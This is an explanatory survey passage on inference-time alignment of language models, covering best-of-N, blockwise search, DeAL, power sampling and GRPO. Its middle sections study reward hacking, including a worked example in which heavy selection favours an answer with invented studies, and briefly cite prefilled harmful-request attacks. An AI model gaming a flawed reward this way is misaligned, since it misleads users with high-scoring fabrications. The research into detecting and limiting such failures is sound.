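Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that, as responses grow longer, the average reward of best-of-N with N = e^Δ approaches that of the optimal model whose KL divergence from the original model is at most Δ. The proof assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of scores for individual tokens. They also showed, without these assumptions, that any method with nearly the optimal reward at a given divergence must produce nearly the optimal distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies text drawn from a Markov chain, where tokens depend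 on earlier ones, as they do in real language models.

Experiments also support best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues cite three studies in which it matched or beat reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence. This may be because a training run can end well short of the tilted distribution.

Best-of-N can't return a response that the reference model never generates. If a good answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 50 samples will include it only about 5% of the time, and it takes 693 samples to have an even chance of getting it. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested this limit with harmful requests in which the attacker also wrote the opening words of the model's answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 54.0% of these attacks. With best-of-64, the highest-scoring response was still harmful for 34.3% of them.

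### Spending the samples better

Best-of-N generates every sample in full, even one that goes wrong in its first sentence. The blockwise version of Controlled Decoding avoids much of this wasted computation by choosing among candidates after every block of tokens. Beirami and colleagues say it generally reaches similar trade-offs to best-of-N with a tenth as many samples.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaSearch, which varies the number of candidates from block to block. Instead of drawing three candidates for each of four blocks, it might draw six for the first block, then three, two and one. Both schedules generate 12 candidate blocks. The idea is that the opening often determines the rest of the response, for example by refusing a harmful request or setting up a calculation correctly.

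Quamar and colleagues compared AdaSearch's front-loaded schedule with best-of-30, using equal compute, on eight models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters and four tasks. They measured how often the chosen response beat an unsteered one. Ties count against the steered response, so a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that steering did harm. AdaSearch did better in 31 of the 32 comparisons, and the average gain for a task ranged from 5 to 9 points. Its largest gain was on GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where Mistral-7B's win rate was 53.7% with best-of-30 and 77.2% with AdaSearch. Its one loss was also on GSM-8K, where Pythia-6.9B's win rate fell from 21.7% to 19.1%. A schedule that saved most of its candidates for the later blocks did worse than an even one. Quamar and colleagues acknowledge that front-loading may not suit every task, since a story can depend on a late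 plot twist and a program on its final line.

AdaSearch relies on a reward model that can judge fragments. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, finish more of the text before scoring it. At each step, their method takes the model's most probable next tokens, extends each one by up to 32 further tokens, and scores the extended text:

score = log-probability of the text so far + λ × reward of the extended text

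DeAL keeps the candidate token with the highest score, discards the extension used to score it and repeats. The reward can be a simple program. Huang and colleagues asked models to write a sentence containing three to five given words and used a program to check for them. Falcon-7B-instruct included all the words 62% of the time with the instruction alone and 80% with DeAL. For summaries of at most ten words, the same model met the limit 16% of the time with the instruction alone, 44% with DeAL alone and 73% with both.

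DeAL's search is slow. With ten candidate tokens, as in the keyword test, it may generate 320 lookahead tokens for every token it keeps. The keyword and summary tests compare DeAL with prompting, so they don't show whether best-of-N would have done as well with the same computation.

A third approach revises complete drafts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, borrow from model predictive control, an engineering technique that plans several steps ahead and keeps updating the plan. Choosing single tokens is hard because their consequences may appear much later, and choosing whole responses is hard because there are so many possibilities. Their method picks out the parts of a draft that earned a high reward, such as a well-translated sentence or a bug fix, and uses them to guide the next draft. They report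 consistent improvements in translating long texts, writing long answers and programming.

All three methods choose among texts that the reference model generates. Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO, also inserts tokens selected using the reward model. Like selective classifier-free guidance, it monitors the entropy of the language model's predictions. Where the entropy is high, GGRO computes the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to the tokens and inserts the token that the gradient indicates would raise the score most. The language model then continues until it reaches another high-entropy point. GGRO generates several such continuations and keeps the one with the highest reward.

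Unlike PPLM, GGRO uses gradients at only a few points, partly because Lin and Zhang found that gradients from a large reward model can be noisy. They report that GGRO matches or exceeds earlier methods, with the largest gains under attack.

### A rare, overrated answer

Better search finds higher-scoring responses, but those responses are better only if the score measures what the user wants. Huang and colleagues steered a model with DeAL using a reward for harmlessness, a reward for helpfulness, or both. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmless on two sets of prompts, and the percentage that were helpful on the second.

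| Reward used | Harmless, HarmfulQ | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 40 | 33 |
| Harmlessness | 100 | 57 | 23 |
| Helpfulness | 20 | 37 | 77 |
| Both | 100 | 67 | 67 |

Every figure is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 prompts per set, so the smaller differences mean little. But rewarding helpfulness alone more than halved the share of harmless answers on HarmfulQ, and adding harmlessness to the reward fixed this.

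Errors in the score are harder to fix, and their effect grows with N. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the evidence on a medicine. The reference model gives an ordinary answer 70% of the time, a good one 29% of the time and one with invented studies 1% of the time. The true quality of these answers is 5, 8 and 1 on a ten-point scale. The reward model scores the first two correctly, but the invented studies lead it to give the third a 9.

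| N | Ordinary wins | Good wins | Invented wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 5.8% | 86.5% | 7.7% | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 0.0% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 13.4% | 86.6% | 8.9 | 1.9 |

The invented answer wins whenever it appears among the samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. Extra samples mostly replace ordinary answers with good ones up to N = 8, then mostly replace good answers with invented ones. At N = 50 the result is worse than a single unselected sample, even though the average score is still rising.

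Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. True quality is hard to measure at scale, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in its place and trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preference labels. As they selected harder for a proxy's score, the gold score first rose and then fell.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare picking the highest-scoring response to the winner's curse in auctions. Just as the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, the highest-scoring response is often one that the reward model overestimated. Drawing more samples creates more chances for a large overestimate.

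### When more samples make results worse

The highest-scoring of N samples falls, on average, at the N/(N+1) quantile of the reward model's scores, which is the 99.5th percentile for 200 samples. The effect of drawing more samples therefore depends on how the reward model ranks responses at the very top. Quality keeps improving if higher-scoring responses there are still better on average, but it eventually falls if they are worse, even when the reward model ranks nearly all other responses correctly.

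Khalaf and colleagues go further and claim to prove that, as N grows, average quality can change direction at most once, whatever the true reward. This can't be right in general. Suppose the medical example also had a one-in-a-million answer that scored 10 and whose true quality was also 10. Average quality would peak near N = 8, collapse by N = 200 and recover after several million samples. Their experiments do show a single peak, and a developer using a realistic number of samples would probably see only that. The "inevitability" in the theorem's name is also too strong, since their own conditions allow quality to improve throughout.

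Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the damage in terms of two quantities. Coverage, written C, measures how much more often an ideal model would give its responses than the reference model does. It is large when good responses are rare. The reward error, ε, is the square root of the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with N large enough compared with C, best-of-N falls short of the ideal model's true reward by at most

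C/N + ε × √N

The first term is the risk of not having drawn a good response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk of selecting a bad response that the reward model overrates, and it grows with N without limit. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow this way. In the medical example, the reward model's only error is 8 points on one response in a hundred, so its average squared error is only 0.64. A reward model can look accurate on typical responses and still fail on those that a large N selects.

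The best N balances the two terms. It is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), but developers rarely know C or ε, and both change from prompt to prompt. Even with the ideal N, the upper bound on the loss is on the order of (C × ε²)^(1/3), while the best bound any method can guarantee is on the order of √(C × ε²). If C × ε² is 0.001, these bounds are about 0.1 and 0.03 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

### Remedies

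The simplest remedy is to stop at the right N. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a set of responses with both proxy and true scores to calculate the point at which stronger selection stops improving the true score. The true scores might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every request. A developer needs them only once, for calibration, but can't use HedgeTune without them.

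Soft best-of-N also helps. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). With 50 samples and λ = 1, the invented medical answer would be picked about 7% of the time instead of 39.5%, and average quality would be about 7.2 instead of 5.2. Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random around a chosen average. If scores are spread evenly, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score. It can therefore substitute for the tilted distribution and takes little computation, but it over-optimises a faulty reward just as best-of-N does unless the developer limits the average number of samples.

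Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. They then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Quality often rose and then fell, and tuning N or λ kept it at its peak. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no steering. These proxies are very small by current standards, so the experiments are better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it would happen in practice.

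Huang and colleagues change the weighting itself. Under the tilted distribution's exponential, a large overestimate can outweigh a very low probability. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential with a straight line:

new probability = reference probability × max(0, reward − c) / β

Here β sets how cautious the method is, and c is a cutoff chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the medical example, β = 0.91 puts the cutoff at 5. The good answer then has a weight of 3 and the invented one a weight of 4, but the good answer is 29 times as common before weighting. The invented answer is therefore chosen only 4% of the time, and average quality is 7.7, higher than best-of-N reaches at any N.

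To sample from this distribution, the method draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate c. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and stops at the first acceptance. Once there are enough samples, drawing more makes the approximation more accurate, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. The developer still has to choose β, and the ideal value depends on the same unknown quantities as the ideal N. If β were below 0.01 in the example, only the invented answer would score above the cutoff.

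Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the unsteered model on GSM8K, on the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice test), and on MATH, which has harder mathematics problems. In each cell, best-of-N comes first and InferenceTimePessimism second.

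| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, selecting from thousands of samples lowered accuracy on GSM8K. The pessimistic method prevented this loss, but its gain of 0.9 is within the margin of error, so it did about as well as not steering. Using a better reward model helped more than using a better selection rule, since best-of-N with the two largest reward models improved accuracy considerably on every test, even with this many samples.

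The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. Even so, best-of-N scored slightly higher in 4 of the 12 cases. Many of the differences are not statistically significant, particularly on MMLU and MATH, where the margins are about 4 to 6 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong answers are an easy case for best-of-N, and that the gap would widen if the reasoning were also graded.

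An imperfect reward can cause problems even when the weights stay frozen. In the medical example, the reference model's chance of writing the invented answer stays at 1%, and selection alone makes that answer common. Reinforcement learning with the same reward aims for a tilted distribution, which at λ = 5 would give the invented answer 84% of the time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also describes reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, both in training and when a model is in use.

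Best-of-N limits the damage somewhat, because it can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was. If a failure occurs in 1% of responses, best-of-8 can't raise that above 8%, whereas training and token-by-token steering have no such cap. A developer who discovers the failure can also lower N immediately instead of retraining the model. But the reward model's scores keep rising despite the failure, so the developer needs some other measure of quality to detect it.

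## Why token-by-token steering misses its target, and sampling methods that correct it

Best-of-N compares finished responses, while classifier-free guidance, proxy-tuning and controlled decoding choose each token before the rest of the response exists. These three methods apply a formula meant for whole responses to one token at a time, so the finished responses follow a different distribution from the one the formula describes. Two small examples show why, and how large the difference can be.

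### Squaring tokens and squaring responses

Suppose a model begins its response with token a 60% of the time and token b 40% of the time. Token a has two equally likely endings, and b has only one. A developer wants to favour responses the model is already likely to give, so they square each response's probability and rescale the results to sum to 1.

| Response | Original model | Squared token by token | Squared as whole responses |
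|---|---|---|---|
| a, first ending | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| a, second ending | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Squaring the first token's probabilities gives 0.36 for a and 0.16 for b, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. The two endings of a are still equally likely after squaring, so each a-response gets about 0.35. Token-by-token squaring therefore makes b, the model's most probable response, the least probable. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 0.09 for each a-response and 0.16 for b, so b remains the most probable.

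The last column shows the power distribution, which raises the probability of every whole response to a power α (here 2) and rescales the results. The column before it shows ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two differ in general. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token, then raises the sum to a power. The power distribution raises the probability of each continuation to the power before adding, which favours tokens with a few likely continuations over tokens with many unlikely ones.

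The error comes from rescaling at every token. After squaring, the two endings of a have probabilities of 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total, while the single ending of b still has probability 1. Rescaling brings both totals to 1, which removes the factor of two between them. A sampler could get the right answer by including these totals when it chooses the first token, since 0.36 × 0.5 and 0.16 × 1 rescale to 0.53 and 0.47, but it would need the probabilities of the endings before making that choice.

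Classifier-free guidance omits a similar factor, which measures how much the prompt will matter later. Suppose two opening tokens each have a probability of 0.5, with or without the prompt. After the first, the prompt has no effect on the continuation. After the second, there are two possible continuations, and the prompt raises the probability of one of them from 0.1 to 0.9. At γ = 2, the formula for whole responses gives the second opening a probability of 0.89. Token-by-token guidance leaves it at 0.5, because the prompted and unprompted predictions for the opening token are the same.

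### When an average hides the best outcome

A value function looks ahead, but the expected reward it predicts can be the wrong quantity. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, each with a probability of 50%. One always leads to a reward of 1, and the other leads to a reward of 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 1 in both cases, so a value function like the one in Controlled Decoding scores the tokens equally and leaves their probabilities unchanged.

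The tilted distribution weights each finished response by exp(λ × reward). At λ = 1, the weights of the safe token's responses average e¹, or about 2.7, while those of the risky token's responses average 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰, or about 2,204. The tilted distribution therefore gives the risky token a probability of 99.9%.

To reproduce this, the value function would have to predict

log of the average of exp(λ × reward)

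over all the ways the reference model might finish the text. In the example, that gives 1 for the safe token and 7.7 for the risky one. With exact predictions of this quantity, sampling one token at a time would produce exactly the tilted distribution. FUDGE, whose goal is a yes-or-no attribute, already meets this condition when its classifier is accurate.

Expected reward is a better approximation when steering is weak or when a token's possible rewards are close together. At λ = 0.1, the tilted distribution gives the risky token a probability of only 51%. Expected reward is also much easier to learn. A developer who samples ten continuations of the risky token has a 35% chance of never seeing the reward of 10, and would then estimate the average weight as 1 instead of 2,203. If a reward model had assigned the 10 by mistake, sampling from the exact target would produce the wrongly scored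 text almost every time.

### The same gap in image generation

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that classifier-free guidance does not sample from its stated target in diffusion models either. That target is the conditional distribution raised to the power γ, divided by the unconditional distribution raised to the power γ − 1. To reach it, a sampler would need the noised version of the target at each noise level. Guidance instead combines the noised versions of the conditional and unconditional distributions, which gives a different result.

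Bradley and Nakkiran work out a case that they can solve exactly. The "images" are single numbers, with a bell-shaped distribution around zero. Its variance is 2 without the condition and 1 with it. They compare two standard samplers: DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which doesn't. Without guidance, the two produce the same distribution. Their formulas give these variances with guidance:

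| γ | Stated target | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Both samplers produce less variety than the target distribution has, and DDIM produces far less. In a second example, the condition selects one of two well-separated clusters, so the stated target is almost the same as the ordinary conditional distribution. Guidance still shifts the samples, and DDIM also skews their distribution.

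According to Bradley and Nakkiran, guided DDPM with very small steps alternates between removing some noise, as an ordinary conditional sampler would, and taking one step of Langevin dynamics, a method that follows a distribution's gradient while adding random noise. The Langevin step targets a sharper distribution, with a strength of 2γ − 1 instead of γ. Langevin dynamics needs many steps to settle into its distribution, but guidance takes only one at each noise level. Guided images can still be good, because people judge them by how they look, and no one had shown that images from the stated target would look better.

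### Keeping many drafts at once

For text, one way to correct the error is to generate many drafts in parallel and track how far each has strayed from the target. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method, called sequential Monte Carlo, to language models. The method adds a token to every draft, multiplies each draft's weight by a correction factor, and resamples, copying drafts with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

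In the squaring example, suppose 1,000 drafts choose their first token by token-level squaring, so that 692 begin with a and 308 with b. At the next token, the method calculates the factor that rescaling would have discarded, which is 0.5 for the a-drafts and 1 for the b-drafts. It multiplies each draft's weight by its factor and resamples. About 529 drafts now begin with a and 471 with b, which matches the distribution for whole responses.

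Lew and colleagues were mainly interested in strict rules. In one demonstration, LLaMA had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. When the only control was to block each token that would break the rule, the model wrote "mortg" and "infl", which were still short enough, and then could not finish the words. Sequential Monte Carlo lowers a draft's weight whenever the rule blocks most of the probability for the next token. If 99% of the probability after "mortg" is on forbidden tokens, that draft keeps a hundredth of its weight and will probably disappear at the next resampling. One of the surviving continuations began "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

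Beam search also keeps several drafts, but it looks for the single most probable response, which is often very short. With many drafts, it completed the sentence as "The Fed says no", an ending with a probability of about 1 in 125,000 under LLaMA-7B. Any particular long ending is even less likely, because the total probability of long endings is spread over an enormous number of them.

Lew and colleagues say their method takes about as much computation as beam search, partly because drafts with the same beginning can share work. Their paper is a workshop abstract with demonstrations instead of benchmark scores, so it shows that the method can work, but not how often. A later paper, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), uses the method to control meaning as well as form.

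Sequential Monte Carlo works poorly when important information arrives late. In the reward example, only one draft in 20 chooses the risky token and goes on to earn the reward of 10. With ten drafts, there is a 60% chance that none of them does, which leaves resampling with no successful draft to copy. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, address this by adding learned value functions, or "twists", that predict how much weight a draft will gain later. Karan and Du describe this as updating the drafts according to their expected future reward. A perfect twist for the tilted distribution would be the average of exp(λ × reward) from the previous example. An imperfect twist does less harm than an inaccurate value function does in ordinary controlled decoding, because the final weights correct for its errors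 if there are enough drafts.

### Rewriting a single draft

Metropolis–Hastings, a method that physicists introduced in 1953, works on one response at a time. It proposes a change, compares the old and new versions, and decides at random whether to accept the new one. The probability of accepting is the smaller of 1 and

(target weight of new / target weight of old) × (chance of proposing old / chance of proposing new)

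Only the ratio of the two target weights matters, so the sampler never has to add up the weights of all possible responses.

Suppose the current response in the squaring example is a with its first ending, and token-level squaring proposes b. The target weights are 0.16 for b and 0.09 for the current response, a ratio of 1.78. Token-level squaring proposes the current response with probability 0.35 and b with probability 0.31, which contributes a factor of 1.125. Multiplying the two gives 2, so the sampler always accepts b. For the reverse change, the product is one half, so the sampler accepts half the time. After many steps, the sampler spends 47% of its time on b, which matches b's share of the target distribution.

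Karan and Du used this method to sample from the power distributions of real language models. They hoped to improve reasoning without training or reward, on the theory that a model can often produce the right answer but doesn't usually do so. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains how this can happen. A correct answer may be more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than all the wrong answers together. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, ordinary sampling is wrong 70% of the time. Sharpening the distribution by raising these probabilities to the fourth power makes the correct answer 92% likely.

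The sampler writes a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it attempts ten revisions. For each one, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on at a temperature of 0.25, and accepts or rejects the result. The power α is 4.

Karan and Du compared this with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimisation), a widely used form of reinforcement learning for reasoning. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem and adjusts the weights to favour those that score better than the others. A program checks the answers, so there is no reward model whose errors training could exploit. The GRPO models were trained on problems from MATH. The tests were 500 competition maths problems (MATH500), programming tasks (HumanEval), 198 graduate-level science questions (from GPQA), and AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers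 to another model's. All scores are percentages for a single final response.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
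| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct** | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

On MATH500, power sampling gave the two Qwen models more than four-fifths of the improvement they got from GRPO, but a low temperature alone gives most of that improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it added 19.4 points, and power sampling added another 5.8.

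Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval for both Qwen models, by 6 and 10 tasks out of 164. The GRPO training used only mathematics problems, so it did not directly target programming. Power sampling's lead for Phi was much larger, at 59.8 points, but it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning because GRPO had made that model worse at programming and barely better at mathematics. Before GRPO training, the two Qwen models also had the same scores as each other on HumanEval and on GPQA, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

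Power sampling kept more variety than GRPO. When Karan and Du counted a MATH500 problem as solved if any of several attempts was right, GRPO's advantage disappeared after the first attempt. Power sampling stayed ahead of both GRPO and the untrained model, but the untrained model caught up when allowed many attempts.

The main drawback of power sampling is the extra computation. For a response of T tokens, it generates about 10 × T / (4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. That is 8.84 times as many at the average length on MATH500, 679 tokens. By the same formula, it would be 40 times as many for a response of 3,072 tokens, the longest that Karan and Du allowed, and about 390 times as many for a chain of thought of 30,000 tokens. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling on a set of problems takes about as much computation as one round of GRPO training on a set of the same size,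 with eight responses per problem. Training happens only once, though, while power sampling needs the extra computation for every response.

### Cheaper power sampling

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated rewriting. It proves that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are the low-temperature probabilities multiplied by a look-ahead factor and rescaled to sum to 1. A token's factor is the sum of p^α over all its possible continuations. In the squaring example, the factor is 0.5 for a and 1 for b.

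The sum is too long to compute, so Ji and colleagues estimate it. For each of the eight most probable candidates, they have the model write eight continuations, raise each continuation's probability to the power α − 1, and average the results. In practice they limit how far they look ahead and choose blocks of tokens. They also use the jackknife, a statistical correction for small samples. Without it, accuracy fell by an average of 4.29 points.

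*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps Metropolis–Hastings but applies it more selectively. Like selective classifier-free guidance, the method uses entropy to find where the model is uncertain. If no token in a block has an entropy above a threshold, the sampler doesn't revise that block. Otherwise it starts its revisions just before the most uncertain tokens and tries five rewrites at a time. Revisions stay within the current block in the local version but can go back to earlier blocks in the global version. The method doesn't correct for the uneven choice of positions, so it is no longer an exact sampler even in principle, although Guo and colleagues found that this had little effect.

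The next table compares these methods on the same two Qwen models. It also includes self-consistency, which generates 16 responses and takes the most common final answer.

| Method | Math-7B: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | 7B: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 | 67.0 | 74.2 | 28.2 |
| Karan and Du | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
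| Ji and colleagues | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 34.9 |
| Guo and colleagues, local | 75.4 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 35.9 |
| Guo and colleagues, global | 75.8 | 60.4 | 42.4 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 35.4 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

Most of the differences between the power samplers are small, and Guo and colleagues report results for the best of four thresholds. When they repeated their runs with eight random seeds, only the improvement on MATH500 was statistically significant. Self-consistency did better than every power sampler on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and slightly better than GRPO.

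The savings in time are clearer. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Ji and colleagues' method took 0.22 minutes per problem, while Karan and Du's took 2.5. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the times were 0.36 and 4.1 minutes, and the accuracies were 74.8% and 73.8%. Guo and colleagues ran both their method and Karan and Du's in the same software. The local version of their method was 3.5 to 12.6 times as fast as Karan and Du's, depending on the test and threshold. The global version, which scored best on GPQA, was only 1.1 to 2.8 times as fast on that test.

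### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

With unlimited computation, Metropolis–Hastings, Ji and colleagues' look-ahead estimate and sequential Monte Carlo would all reach the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that they don't get close to it with realistic amounts. They found that at α = 4, Metropolis–Hastings accepts almost any rewrite that is more probable than the current text and then gets stuck. In Ji and colleagues' estimate, the probabilities of long continuations differ so widely that the most probable one determines nearly the whole average.

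Talwar and colleagues also examined Power-SMC, a version of sequential Monte Carlo for the power distribution. With 64 drafts, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight drafts still carried meaningful weight. By the end, all the drafts descended from six beginnings.

If these methods mostly pick out probable text, a simpler method should work as well. Talwar and colleagues sampled 16 drafts at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. They also tried best-of-N, scoring each response by the model's own average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

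| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Keeping the most probable drafts | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Best-of-N by average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Fine-tuned towards the power distribution | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Keeping the most probable drafts did about as well as Power-SMC on this test, but 1.5 to 3.2 points worse on GPQA. The table doesn't include the samplers from Karan and Du or from Ji and colleagues, so the evidence that simple selection can replace them is less direct.

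The last row tests whether the power distribution is a useful target. It is also a tilted distribution, with the model's own log-probability as the reward and λ = α − 1, so reinforcement learning can train a model toward it directly. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned each model this way and got much closer to the target than Power-SMC had. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved to 78.4% on MATH500, and its GPQA score of 41.0% was about six points higher than with low-temperature sampling. Phi gained less than it had from Power-SMC.

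Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, began to give uselessly short answers. This is the "no" problem from beam search. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a high power favours short responses. The inference-time samplers avoid the problem because they don't get close enough to their target.

The power distribution also favours responses that are individually likely, while a user usually cares about the answer rather than its wording. In the squaring example, suppose both a-responses give the correct answer in different words. The original model is right 60% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses lowers that to 53%, while squaring token by token raises it to 69%, even though it misses the power distribution.

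Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found a related problem in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They combined power sampling at α = 4 with majority voting over eight responses, and tested it on three models and three benchmarks. Compared with voting on ordinary samples, accuracy fell in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. Power sampling can reverse a vote when the correct answer's probability is split among several responses. Suppose three ways of reaching the correct answer each have a probability of 0.15, and one way of reaching a wrong answer has 0.25. The correct answer wins an ordinary vote by 45 to 25, but loses by 28 to 72 after the probabilities are raised to the fourth power. They also note that a fixed α barely changes the distribution on some problems and collapses it on others. Their remedy weights responses by their rank within each problem and limits the advantage of the top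 few, which they report reverses the losses.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Karan and Du's results bear on a wider dispute about how reinforcement learning improves reasoning. On one view, it mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. In support, Karan and Du cite several 2025 studies in which models given enough attempts per problem solved more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. The trained models' responses also tended to be ones to which the original models already assigned high probability. Talwar and colleagues add that mathematical reasoning can improve even when the reward has little or no relation to correctness, and that training on a single example can recover most of the usual gain.

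*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) cites a related account in which a model that improves without outside reward acquires no new information but needs fewer attempts to find a good solution. The method in *Sharpen Without Search*, for example, trains a model on its own power distribution, with no reward for correctness. A single response from the trained model beat power sampling with 64 candidates by 2.4 points on MATH500 and 3.5 points on GSM8K.

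Power sampling nearly matches GRPO on MATH500 without changing the model, which strengthens the case that GRPO's gains come from sharpening. Ji and colleagues also applied their sampler to DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained with GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by only one point, from 49.2% to 50.2%, while the version without reinforcement learning gained about ten points. This smaller gain would be expected if GRPO had already done most of the sharpening.

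But sharpening, unlike reinforcement learning, can't change which of two responses is more probable, because it raises all probabilities to the same power. If a wrong response is three times as likely as the correct one, α = 4 makes it 81 times as likely. A reward for correctness can reverse the order. In the tilted distribution with λ = 5 and a reward of 1 for being right, the correct response becomes about 49 times as likely as the wrong one. GRPO scored about three points higher than Ji and colleagues' sampler on MATH500 for all three model pairs they tested. This fits the idea that the reward adds something that sharpening can't, but three points is only about 15 of the 500 problems, and better sampling might close the gap.

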